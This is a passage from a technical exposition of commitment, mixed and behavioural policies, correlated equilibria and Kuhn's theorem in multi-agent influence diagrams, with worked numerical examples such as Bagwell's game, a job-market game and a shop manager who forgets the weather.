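A cost of observation can remove the value of commitment, just as an observation error can. If a follower is sure that the leader chose S, it has no reason to pay even a small cost to check, and a leader who knows that the follower won't check prefers C. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, a small cost of observation gives the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation. Commitment regains its value if the agents are less than fully rational.

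In Bagwell's two-action game, however, randomising also preserves the leader's advantage. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by k, where k is at most 1/2. The leader chooses S with probability 1 − k and C with probability k, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses S without looking. Looking gains the follower 1 when the leader chose C, so the expected gain equals the loss of k. The leader gets 5 from S, and an average of 5 from C, which yields 4 or 6 with equal probability.

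### Seeing an action and seeing a policy

The edge L → F lets the follower observe whether the leader chose S or C, but not the decision rule that produced the choice. The follower can't distinguish a leader who always chooses S from one who tossed a coin and happened to get S.

In an equilibrium the follower already has a correct belief about the leader's rule, but seeing the rule still matters when the leader considers changing it. To check for an equilibrium, we hold the follower's rule fixed and ask whether the leader could gain by switching. If the follower sees the leader's rule, its response under that fixed rule can change when the leader switches, so the leader can influence the follower by its choice of rule.

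Suppose the follower sees the leader's rule, which gives S probability x, but not the action it selects. By the calculation above, with x in place of b, the follower chooses S if x is above 1/2 and C if it is below.

| Leader's probability of S | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 4 | 4 |
| 1/4 | C | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 1/2 | S or C | 5.5 or 3.5 | 2.5 |
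| 3/4 | S | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | S | 5 | 2 |

The leader does best with an even mix, which gives it 5.5 if the follower breaks the tie by choosing S. The assumption about ties matters little, because a leader who chooses S 51% of the time makes the follower strictly prefer S and still gets 5.49. The leader can get as close to 5.5 as it likes by lowering that probability toward one half.

Mixing helps because the leader prefers C when the follower chooses S, so the leader uses C as often as it can without making the follower switch from S. This works only if the follower can't see the result of the draw. If the follower sees both the rule and the action, it responds to each action separately, so the leader gets 4 + x and should choose S every time, for a payoff of 5.

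An imperfect signal of the action gives a result in between. If the follower knows the leader's rule and sees the action with error rate ε, it will still choose S after either signal as long as x is at least 1 − ε. The leader's best rule is then x = 1 − ε, which gives it a payoff of 6 − x = 5 + ε. With 10% errors the leader gets 5.1, more than the 5 it would get if the follower saw the action perfectly. When the follower could not see the rule, the same error rate lowered the leader's payoff to 4.875 or less. Bagwell's result therefore applies to leaders whose *action* is all the follower can observe. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study this combination of a known policy and a noisy action in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and prove that an equilibrium always exists.

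An agent that would be harmed if others saw its action can also protect itself by letting them see only its policy. If the robot sees only that the star's rule is to toss a coin, it can't predict the star's move, and the star escapes half the time, as before. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that in games between two agents, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

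The usual example of a follower learning a leader's probabilities is a security game, in which a defender decides which targets to guard and an attacker watches before striking. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that analysts let the defender commit to a randomised policy because the attacker can observe the defender's actions repeatedly and learn how often each occurs. This depends on the defender keeping the same policy throughout and on what the attacker can observe. Conitzer's paper is about attackers who can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

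### Two ways to represent commitment to a policy

An ordinary edge from L shows the follower only the leader's action, so a modeller who wants the follower to see the leader's decision rule has to change the MAID. One way is to add a decision node R whose values are decision rules. In Bagwell's game, these are the five rules in the first column of the table above. L becomes a chance node with R as its parent, and it takes the value S with the probability that R specifies. An edge R → F lets the follower see the chosen rule, and there is no edge L → F. The result is an ordinary Stackelberg game in which the leader's action is to choose a rule.

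MAID nodes have finitely many values, so R can offer only some of the possible probabilities. If the leader's original decision has parents, each value of R has to specify a probability for every decision context, and the number of values grows quickly with the number of contexts. If the leader commits before learning some fact, there is no edge from that fact to R, although the chosen rule may make the leader's action depend on the fact.

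With this method, the agent who acts last can be the leader. In the job-market game, the firm normally decides after the worker. If the firm first publishes a binding hiring rule, the MAID gets a new decision node for that rule, with edges to the worker's decision and to the firm's offer, which becomes a chance node.

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and the firm promises an offer to everyone who studied and to 3/5 of those who did not. A hard-working worker gets 4 by studying and 3 by not studying, so it studies. A lazy worker gets 3 either way, but strictly prefers not to study if the firm raises the rate slightly above 3/5. The firm's payoff is 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 3/5 × 2 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 in each of the three equilibria without commitment. No other rule the firm could announce in advance gives it a higher payoff.

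The firm could not get 0.9 without the commitment. Under this rule, only lazy workers apply without a degree, so once they apply, the firm would rather reject them all than make the offers it committed to. But if workers expected to be rejected without a degree, the lazy ones would study too.

The other way to represent a commitment is to intervene on the decision-rule node of the mechanised graph. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) fixes the leader's decision-rule node to one rule and lets the follower see this before choosing its own rule. The follower then has a single-agent problem, because the leader's behaviour is now part of its environment. This method adds no new decision to the game and lets the leader commit to any probability. But the leader's choice of rule is now outside the game, so to find the best commitment the modeller has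 to compare the leader's payoffs across all possible rules.

Their example has a leader who chooses top or bottom and a follower who chooses left or right:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 3 | 2 |

Top is always better for the leader, so without commitment the leader plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even mix also makes the follower choose right and gives the leader 3.5. If the leader commits to top with probability p, the follower gets 2(1 − p) from right and p from left, and so chooses right as long as p is at most 2/3. The best commitment is therefore top with probability 2/3, which gives the leader 3⅔. Unlike in Bagwell's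 game, the follower also benefits from a commitment to bottom, getting 2 instead of 1.

A commitment the follower doesn't know about is worse for the leader than no commitment. If the leader secretly binds itself to bottom, the follower still chooses left and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues print 2 here, but their payoffs give 1. In Bagwell's game without an edge, a leader secretly bound to S gets 3 instead of 4.

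### Interventions that agents know about

The same distinction applies to interventions from outside the game. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents know about it when they choose their decision rules, and *post-policy* if it takes effect after they have chosen. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a decision-rule node or another of the added parents, and the agents' rules can adjust. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable, such as the worker's education, and leaves the rules as they were. Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference comes from what agents know when they decide, although the names suggest a sequence in time.

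Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the job-market game when half of all workers are hard-working. Suppose an outsider forces every worker to go to university and the firm does not know. Studying lowers a worker's payoff by 3/2 on average across hard-working and lazy workers. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm sees no graduates, so it may plan to offer them jobs with any probability q. The worker's average payoff under the intervention is then 5q − 3/2, which can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. In the other two equilibria the firm hires every graduate, so the average payoff is 7/2. Their paper reports the two end points, −3/2 and 7/2.

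For the pre-policy case they use a different intervention, the lottery described earlier, which gives the worker 17/4. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, since a lottery spares half the workers the cost of studying. Working out the two missing cases from the same payoffs allows a fair comparison:

| Intervention | Worker's payoff if the firm does not know | Worker's payoff if the firm knows |
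|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to study | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half to study | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

In both rows the worker does at least as well when the firm knows about the intervention. If it knows, it ignores education and makes everyone an offer. Otherwise it keeps using a rule suited to workers who chose their own education, and may reject some workers.

In larger systems, some agents may know about a change while others do not. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one company depends on how the other companies adapt and whether they have heard about it. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to cover such cases. In one of their examples, the worker has another job offer that the firm does not know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not told the worker about.

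Mishra and colleagues prove that any such pattern of knowledge can be written as a series of changes to the game, in which each agent chooses its policy at the stage that matches what it knows. To represent the different things the worker and the firm know, one can apply the job offer, let the worker choose, undo the offer, apply the quotas and let the firm choose. The stages are steps in a calculation and need not happen in that order or at different times.

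They use the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a change that only one agent hears about. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, can each cooperate or defect. Both serve one year if they cooperate and two if they defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is always better for each, so together they serve four years. Now Alice alone hears that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game as she sees it, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. If she tosses a coin to choose between the two actions while Bob defects, they serve 4.5 years in total on average, so the offer has made things worse. This can happen only if Alice thinks Bob may have heard the news too. If she knew he had not, she would expect him to defect, and she would defect too, to serve two years instead of five.

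## Pure, behavioural and mixed policies

The leader in Bagwell's game has one decision, so it can randomise only once. An agent with several decisions can randomise separately at each one, or randomly choose a plan for all of them before play. The difference matters because some games have an equilibrium only if agents can randomise in advance.

### When the agent randomises

Take the manager of a shop. In the morning the manager sees whether the weather is wet or dry and decides whether to put umbrellas in the window. In the afternoon the manager sees whether the umbrellas are in the window, but has forgotten the weather, and decides whether to cut their price. The MAID has an edge from the weather to the first decision and one from the first decision to the second, but none from the weather to the second. (The story is only an illustration, but Hammond and colleagues analyse a diagram of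 this shape.)

The manager has four decision contexts: wet, dry, umbrellas in the window, and umbrellas not in the window. Each offers two actions.

| Policy | When the agent randomises | What specifies it for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Never | One of 2⁴ = 16 lists of actions |
| Behavioural | Separately at each decision | 4 probabilities, one per context |
| Mixed | Once, before play | 15 probabilities, for 16 lists |
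| Behavioural mixture | Once before play, then again at each decision | A distribution over infinitely many behavioural policies |

A pure policy is a list with one action for each context, such as "window if wet, no window if dry, cut the price if they are in the window, keep it if they are not". A mixed policy gives each of the 16 lists a probability, and any 15 of these determine the last because all 16 add up to 1. The behavioural mixture includes the other three types as special cases. It becomes a behavioural policy if the first draw always gives the same result, and a mixed policy if the rules that follow the first draw never randomise.

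Game theorists use the same terms for game trees. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) distinguishes mixed strategies, in which a player picks a whole plan at random at the outset, from behaviour strategies, in which the player randomises at every information set. The MAID literature is less consistent. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) uses "mixed" for any decision rule that randomises, so its mixed policies are behavioural policies here.

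### The random draw as a node

An ordinary MAID has no node for a random draw that happens before play and affects several decisions. Fox and colleagues add one, called a *correlation node* C, with no parents and an edge to each of the agent's decisions. For a mixed policy, the values of C are the agent's pure policies. The shop manager's C has 16 values and edges to the window and price decisions.

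C is a decision node because the manager chooses the probabilities of the 16 lists. Its decision-rule node in the mechanised graph, Π_C, holds those probabilities. The window and price decisions remain decision nodes, but their rules are now deterministic and follow the list's entry for the current context. Each edge from a decision-rule node is one draw, so the mechanised graph shows where the randomness enters. A behavioural policy has two random draws, one at each of the manager's decisions. A mixed policy has only one, at C. In a behavioural mixture, the values of C are behavioural policies, and all three draws can be random.

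The information edge from C to the price decision represents an assumption about memory. A manager who uses a mixed policy may have forgotten the morning's weather but must still know in the afternoon which list came up, perhaps because it is pinned to the office wall. This knowledge can link the two decisions in ways that the position of the umbrellas alone cannot, so some of the manager's mixed policies have no behavioural equivalent.

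### Matching a behavioural policy with a mixed one

In the other direction the manager always has an equivalent. Suppose the manager's behavioural policy has these probabilities:

- umbrellas in the window if wet: 3/4
- umbrellas in the window if dry: 1/4
- price cut if they are in the window: 2/3
- price cut if they are not: 1/2

To build the matching mixed policy, the manager does all the randomising before the shop opens. For each of the four contexts, the manager draws an action with the probability that the behavioural policy gives it, independently of the other draws, and writes the result down. The four results make up a pure policy. The list quoted above, for instance, comes up with probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 3/16. In general, with π for the behavioural policy and μ for the mixed one:

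μ(list) = product over all contexts c of π(the list's action at c | c)

Now compare the two policies on a wet day. Under the behavioural policy, the umbrellas go in the window and the price then falls with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Under the mixed policy, four lists lead to this outcome. They agree on the two entries that the day calls for and differ in the two that it never reaches:

| Entry for "dry" | Entry for "not in the window" | Probability of the list |
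|---|---|---|
| Window | Cut | 1/16 |
| Window | Keep | 1/16 |
| No window | Cut | 3/16 |
| No window | Keep | 3/16 |

These add up to 1/2 as well. The unused entries make no difference, because the probabilities of their possible values sum to 1.

The general proof has the same steps. In any complete course of play, each of the agent's decisions d₁, …, dₘ occurs in exactly one context. A list produces d₁, …, dₘ if and only if it has the right entry at each of those m contexts. The agent drew the entries independently, so this has probability π(d₁ | context 1) × … × π(dₘ | context m), which is also what the behavioural policy contributes to the product formula for the whole game. The factors for chance and for the other agents are the same in both cases, so every course of play has the same probability under the two policies, whatever the other agents do, and every agent gets the same expected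 utility.

The proof requires the m entries to be distinct so that their draws are independent. They are distinct if no decision rule governs more than one of the agent's moves in a single play. The agent need not remember everything it has observed, so the proof still applies when the manager forgets the weather.

Suppose one decision rule governs two moves and the agent sees the same thing both times. A behavioural policy that chooses "left" with probability p draws independently at each move, so it gives one left and one right with probability 2p(1 − p). A pure policy assigns only one action to that context, so it gives the same action both times, and no mixture of pure policies can produce one of each. Such agents are called absent-minded, and for them a behavioural policy can do better than every mixed policy.

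Harold Kuhn's 1953 theory of game trees excluded such agents because it did not allow two points in one information set to lie on the same play (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*). Later game theorists dropped this restriction, and some then restored it as an explicit assumption. For example, *On mixed and behavioural strategies* (Aliprantis, Glycopantis and Muir, 2009) discusses a result for games in which no path meets an information set more than once.

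The construction above spreads probability over all 16 lists, but matching a behavioural policy may need far fewer. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) uses a refinement of a 1996 result by Koller and Megiddo for players with perfect recall. If all the player's choices are between two actions, the number of pure policies needed is at most one more than the number of information sets. A manager who still remembered the weather in the afternoon would have six information sets, two in the morning and four in the afternoon. They would therefore have 64 pure policies, but matching any given behavioural policy would need at most seven of them.

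### Randomising against fixed opponents

If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent that is not absent-minded never gains by randomising. The expected utility of a mixed policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its pure policies, so at least one of those pure policies does at least as well. The same is true of behavioural policies, because each behavioural policy of such an agent has an equivalent mixed policy.

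Fox and colleagues prove this one decision at a time. With everything else held fixed, the agent's expected utility is a weighted sum of its action probabilities in a given context. Moving all the probability to the action with the largest weight cannot lower the total, and repeating this for every context produces a pure policy.

In the job-market game's equilibrium with a coin toss, the worker's policy is equivalent to choosing "study only if hard-working" or "never study" with equal probability. Against the firm's equilibrium policy, both options and the random choice between them give the worker an expected payoff of 4, so the worker could stop randomising without lowering this payoff.

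The worker randomises because of how the firm would respond otherwise. When a worker has no degree, the firm's best response would be to always make an offer if the worker never studied, and to always reject if the worker studied only when hard-working. Only an even draw between these two policies makes the firm indifferent, as the equilibrium requires. Bagwell's leader gains by announcing a coin toss, but there the follower adapts to the announced rule, so the opponent's policy isn't fixed.

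### Why a mixed equilibrium always exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. Every MAID has finitely many variables with finitely many values, so each agent has finitely many pure policies. We can therefore write the game as a table in which each cell gives the agents' expected utilities for one combination of pure policies. For the job-market game, the table has four rows and four columns. Nash's theorem applies to this table, so every MAID has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies, even if its agents have imperfect recall.

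The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that there is a profile in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others. The theorem requires, among other things, that every blend of two best responses is also a best response. Mixed policies meet this condition. If "always do the first thing" and "always do the second" both earn the maximum, a random draw between them does too, because the agent ends up doing one or the other.

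Blending two behavioural policies that are both best responses can produce one that is not. Suppose an agent makes two choices, with no edge between them, and gets a good payoff only if they match. "Left both times" and "right both times" may both be best responses. The behavioural policy halfway between them tosses a coin at each decision, so the choices differ half the time. Fox and colleagues trace the possible absence of a behavioural equilibrium to this failure.

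If no agent is absent-minded, then in a mixed equilibrium no agent can gain by switching to a behavioural policy either. Every behavioural policy has an equivalent mixed policy, and the equilibrium already rules out gains from switching to another mixed policy. For an absent-minded agent, the equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to another mixed policy.

### Why behavioural policies are still often preferred

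Existence is a strong argument for mixed policies, but they take many more numbers to write down. The manager's behavioural policy takes 4 numbers and the mixed policy takes 15. If the manager had three two-valued observations at each decision instead of one, there would be 16 contexts, so a behavioural policy would take 16 numbers and a mixed policy 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535.

Behavioural policies also seem to describe most single agents more naturally. People who randomise usually do so when they come to a decision, and few plan for every contingency at the start and then follow that plan. Fox and colleagues make an exception for teams whose members cannot communicate once they have set out. Such a team would quite plausibly agree on a shared random number beforehand.

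The other objection is that a mixed policy can correlate two decisions that the graph shows as unconnected, which a behavioural policy cannot do.

A simplified version of an example from Hammond and colleagues shows how correlating one agent's choices can affect other agents. One agent makes two yes-or-no choices, A and B, with no edge between them. A second agent, the encoder, chooses whether a signal will copy A or reverse it. A third agent, the guesser, sees the signal but not the encoder's choice, and wins by guessing B correctly. If the first agent randomises separately at A and B, the signal carries no information about B, so the encoder's choice doesn't matter to the guesser. If the first agent instead tosses one coin to choose yes both times or no both times, the signal reveals B exactly, but only to someone who knows whether the encoder copied or reversed A. The encoder's decision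 rule is then relevant to the guesser's, although the original graph does not show this dependence. Adding the node C, with edges to A and B, makes it visible.

Hammond and colleagues use the full example to show a limit of Nash's result, since the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies but no subgame perfect equilibrium as they define it for MAIDs. The first agent has to use that single coin toss in equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires the guesser to respond optimally both after "copy" and after "reverse", because the guesser's problem is separate from the encoder's choice in the original graph. No policy can do this, because the guesser cannot see which occurred and the two best responses are opposite.

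### A draw shared by several agents

A single draw can also coordinate different agents. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a whole profile of pure policies from a distribution κ that everyone knows, and tells each agent which policy to follow. The agents are free to disobey. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by doing so, given what it has learned from its own recommendation. For every agent i, every recommended policy πᵢ and every alternative πᵢ′:

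Σ κ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) × EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ κ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) × EUᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ is a profile of the other agents' pure policies, and both sums run over all such profiles. Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies satisfies this condition, with κ as the product of the agents' mixed policies. Every MAID therefore has a correlated equilibrium too.

Fox and colleagues again add a node C with no parents to the graph. This time it acts as a chance node, because κ is fixed in advance and no agent in the game chooses it. If the mediator announces the draw publicly, C has an edge to every decision. If the recommendations are private, an extra node between C and each agent's decision passes on only that agent's recommendation.

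Whether players receive a signal privately or publicly can affect the payoffs they can reach. Suppose two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. If both give way, each gets 6. If one goes and the other gives way, they get 7 and 2 respectively. If both go, each gets 0. There are two pure equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other gives way, and a mixed one in which each gives way with probability 2/3 and gets 14/3. After a public announcement, the drivers must play one of these equilibria, so their combined payoff is at most 28/3, or about 9.3.

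Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among "both give way", "only the first goes" and "only the second goes", and tells each driver only its own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will give way, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to go or to give way, and gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by going. So both obey, and each gets 5 on average, for a combined payoff of 10.

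### Recommendations in stages

In some games even private recommendations don't help, because they give an agent too much information too early. Fox and colleagues show this with a variant of the job-market game in which signalling doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and she sends Bob one of two signals. Bob sees the signal but not her temperament, then decides whether to offer her a job.

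| Alice | Bob's decision | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Offer | 4 | 10 |
| Lazy | Offer | 6 | 0 |
| Either | Reject | 0 | 6 |

Alice and Bob each have four pure policies, and each policy has three alternatives, so a correlated equilibrium must satisfy 24 inequalities. Fox and colleagues solve them and find that Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6 in every correlated equilibrium.

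A shorter argument also shows that Bob never makes an offer in equilibrium. The mediator tells Alice her whole policy, including the signal she should send if she has the other temperament. Both types of Alice want the job, so each would send whichever signal is more likely to lead to an offer, given that recommendation. In equilibrium the two types must therefore get offers at the same rate, say h. An offer gains Bob 4 if Alice is hard-working and loses him 6 if she is lazy, so his average payoff is 6 + h × (1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 6) = 6 − h. He can always get 6 by rejecting everyone, so h must be 0.

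Fox and colleagues avoid this by having the mediator release its advice in stages. In their *MAID correlated equilibrium*, the mediator still draws a full profile of pure policies at the start, but it tells an agent the recommended action for a context only when that context arises. An agent who disobeys gets no further advice. The idea comes from von Stengel and Forges (2008), who defined it for game trees in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*.

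In the hiring example, the mediator picks one of the two signals at random as a password. If Alice is hard-working, it tells her the password. If she is lazy, it recommends a signal at random, independently of the password. The mediator advises Bob to make Alice an offer if her signal matches the password and to reject her otherwise.

Hard-working Alice obeys, since the password gets her the job for certain. Lazy Alice doesn't know which signal is the password, so she has a one-half chance of getting the job whatever she sends and gains nothing by disobeying. Bob hears "offer" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and Alice is then hard-working with probability 2/3. Making an offer is then worth 2/3 × 10 = 20/3 to him, more than the 6 he gets by rejecting her. When he hears "reject", he knows that she is lazy. Alice's average payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 3.5, up from 0, and Bob's is 3/4 × 20/3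 + 1/4 × 6 = 6.5, up from 6.

The gain depends on the mediator being able to withhold the password from Alice when she is lazy. If she could get it by claiming to be hard-working, she would always send it. Bob would then average only 5 by following the advice, so he would go back to rejecting everyone. The model avoids this problem by assuming that an agent receives the advice for a context only if that context has occurred. A real mediator would need some way to check Alice's temperament, and might then be able to tell Bob directly.

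Staging also makes the equilibrium easier to compute. Fox and colleagues show that a computer can find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some power of the game's size) if the agents have sufficient recall and the graph is close enough to a tree. When they wrote, nobody knew whether this was also true of ordinary correlated equilibria in game trees, where the number of pure policies can grow exponentially. Cheval and colleagues have since proved that, for game trees with perfect recall and any number of players, finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table. No polynomial-time method is known for either problem.

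## Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

An agent that remembers everything it saw and did can always replace a mixed policy with an equivalent behavioural one. This is not always possible for the shop manager who forgets the weather.

An agent in a MAID has *perfect recall* if we can put its decisions in an order D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ such that each decision, along with all its parents, is a parent of every later one. If Pa(D) is the set of parents of D, the condition is

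Pa(Dⱼ) ∪ {Dⱼ} ⊆ Pa(Dₖ) whenever j < k

This applies the no-forgetting convention to one agent's decisions and doesn't require the agent to know anything about the other agents. If a single order of this kind covers all the agents' decisions, the game has *perfect information*. An agent with only one decision has perfect recall automatically, so the worker, the firm and both players in Bagwell's game have it.

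### Checking a graph

Under perfect recall, each decision has at least one more parent than the decision before it, because it has all of that decision's parents and also the decision itself. This gives a quick test for each agent:

1. List the agent's decisions by number of parents, starting with the fewest. If two decisions have the same number, the agent does not have perfect recall.
2. Check that each decision in the list, and all of its parents, are parents of the next decision in the list. If this ever fails, the agent does not have perfect recall.

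It is enough to check perfect recall between consecutive decisions. If the parents of D₂ include D₁ and its parents, and the parents of D₃ include D₂ and its parents, then the parents of D₃ also include D₁ and its parents.

The shop manager fails step 1, because the window and price decisions have one parent each. An edge from the weather to the price decision would fix this. Suppose the manager also decides in the evening whether to order more umbrellas, and by then knows the day's sales, what was in the window and whether the price fell. With the added edge, the three decisions have one, two and three parents, so they pass step 1. They fail step 2, because the weather is a parent of the price decision but not of the evening one.

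### The same condition on a game tree

On a game tree, perfect recall can be defined using a player's *record of experience* at a node, which lists, in order, the player's information sets on the path to that node and the action the player took at each. A player has perfect recall if all the nodes in any one information set have the same record. Foo and Schipper (2025) prove in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that this definition is equivalent to the usual one, even in games where players may not know that some moves exist.

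Suppose an agent chooses heads (H) or tails (T) at a decision A and again at a decision B. If it does not see its choice at A when it gets to B, the tree has two nodes for B in one information set. The record contains H at one node and T at the other, so the agent does not have perfect recall.

Kuhn's own definition, from 1953, requires that if a player's pure strategy can lead to one node in an information set, it can lead to all of them. A strategy that starts with H can lead to only one of the two nodes for B, so the agent fails this test too. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, prove that Kuhn's definition is equivalent to three later ones, by Selten, by Osborne and Rubinstein, and by Perea.

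They also add a new definition of perfect recall, which treats each choice as the set of final outcomes it leaves open. A player has perfect recall exactly when, for any two of the player's choices, either they have no outcome in common or one contains the other. Choosing H at A leaves open HH and HT. If the agent cannot see A, choosing H at B leaves open HH and TH. These sets share HH, but neither contains the other. If the agent can see A, "H at B after H at A" leaves open only HH, which the first set contains.

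A MAID with perfect recall always converts to a tree with perfect recall. Nodes in the same information set of the tree share the values of the decision's parents. Under perfect recall, those parents include everything the agent saw and did at its earlier decisions, so the agent's past observations and actions are the same at every node in the set.

The graph definition is also close to the one in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020), which does not use a game tree. That paper treats a player as a group of agents who each act once. The player has perfect recall if each agent, when it acts, knows at least what the player's earlier agents did and knew.

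### The theorem and a worked example

Two policies of an agent are *equivalent* if they give every complete course of play the same probability, whatever policies the other agents use. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in finite game trees without absent-mindedness, a player has perfect recall if and only if each of the player's mixed strategies has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper point out that most textbooks prove that perfect recall is sufficient for this but not that it is necessary.

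Hammond and colleagues prove that if an agent in a MAID has perfect recall, then for every mixed policy μ there is a behavioural policy π that gives the same joint distribution over all the variables. They fix the other agents' policies before choosing π, but they construct π from μ alone, so the same π matches μ whatever policies the other agents use.

Take the agent that chooses heads or tails twice, and include the edge A → B so that it sees its first choice. A pure policy then has three entries: an action at A, an action at B after H, and an action at B after T. Suppose the agent draws from three pure policies before play:

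| Pure policy | At A | At B after H | At B after T | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, then copy | H | H | T | 0.5 |
| T, then H | T | H | H | 0.3 |
| H, then T | H | T | T | 0.2 |

The agent chooses H at A under two of these policies, so the behavioural policy gives H probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. At B after H, the agent must have drawn one of those two policies. The one that chooses H again has probability 0.5, so the behavioural policy gives H probability 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 5/7. At B after T, the agent must have drawn "T, then H", so it chooses H with probability 1.

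| Course of play | Mixed policy | Behavioural policy |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0.5 | 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 |
| H, T | 0.2 | 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 |
| T, H | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| T, T | 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |

The average of the column "At B after H" should include only the policies under which the agent reaches that context. Averaging over all three policies would include one under which the agent never does, which would give H a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the course H, H a probability of 0.56.

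### Why the construction works

The general proof repeats this calculation for any number of decisions. For a given course of play, let c₁, …, cₘ be the agent's decision contexts and d₁, …, dₘ its actions. Let Wⱼ be the total weight that μ gives to pure policies that choose d₁ in c₁, d₂ in c₂, and so on up to dⱼ in cⱼ. Let W₀ = 1, the weight of all the pure policies together. For the course H, H in the example, W₁ = 0.7 and W₂ = 0.5. The behavioural policy is

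π(dⱼ | cⱼ) = Wⱼ ÷ Wⱼ₋₁

This is the probability that the pure policy the agent drew chooses dⱼ in cⱼ, given that it chose all of the agent's earlier actions.

A decision rule at Dⱼ may depend only on cⱼ, but Wⱼ₋₁ depends on all the earlier contexts and actions. Under perfect recall, cⱼ includes all of these, so cⱼ and dⱼ together determine both weights. This is the only step that needs perfect recall.

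The probabilities add up to 1 because every pure policy that counts towards Wⱼ₋₁ chooses exactly one action in cⱼ. Summing Wⱼ over the actions available in cⱼ therefore gives Wⱼ₋₁, and dividing by Wⱼ₋₁ gives 1.

**The product cancels.** The behavioural policy contributes one factor per decision to the probability of the course of play:

W₁/W₀ × W₂/W₁ × … × Wₘ/Wₘ₋₁ = Wₘ

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving Wₘ, the probability that the agent draws a pure policy with all the required actions. The mixed policy contributes the same factor. The remaining factors do not change, so the course of play has the same probability as under the mixed policy. If the other agents also use mixed policies, the two probabilities are equal for every combination of pure policies those agents might draw, and so also on average.

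**Contexts of probability zero don't affect the result.** The formula would divide by zero if no pure policy with positive weight made the earlier choices that lead to cⱼ. Hammond and colleagues give all actions equal probability in such a context, but any other rule would work. At the earliest decision where Wⱼ is 0, the factor in the product is 0 ÷ Wⱼ₋₁ = 0, so the behavioural policy gives the course of play probability zero. The mixed policy also gives it probability zero, because Wₘ can't be larger than Wⱼ. For example, if the agent dropped "T, then H" from its draw, it would never choose T at A, so its rule at B after T would make no difference.

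Only the agent's own policy can make Wⱼ₋₁ zero. If chance or the other agents prevent a context from occurring, the weights are still positive, and the behavioural policy copies what the mixed policy would have done there. The arbitrary rule can still matter for subgame perfect equilibrium, because equal probabilities may be a poor choice in a context that the agent's own plan never reaches. A modeller would then need to pick a better one.

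### Deleting the edge

Without the edge A → B, "H, then copy" is no longer a legal policy, because copying requires the agent to see its first choice. The agent can still produce the same outcomes by drawing "H, H" with probability 0.5, "T, H" with 0.3 and "H, T" with 0.2.

The formula still gives H a probability of 5/7 at B if the agent chose H at A, and 1 if it chose T. But B now has only one context, so a legal decision rule can contain only one probability for H. The sums and the cancellation are still correct, but the argument fails at the step that requires the rule to use only what the agent sees.

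No other behavioural policy works. The mixed policy never produces T, T. An agent that randomises independently at A and B can avoid T, T only by always choosing H at one of them, but the mixed policy chooses T with probability 0.3 at A and 0.2 at B. A behavioural policy with these probabilities would produce T, T with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

To carry out the mixed policy without the edge, the agent would need something like the shop manager's list on the office wall. Foo and Schipper take the lack of recall to rule this out. In their example, a player mixes between "left, then left" and "right, then right", but by the second move has forgotten the first.

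### Behavioural equilibria

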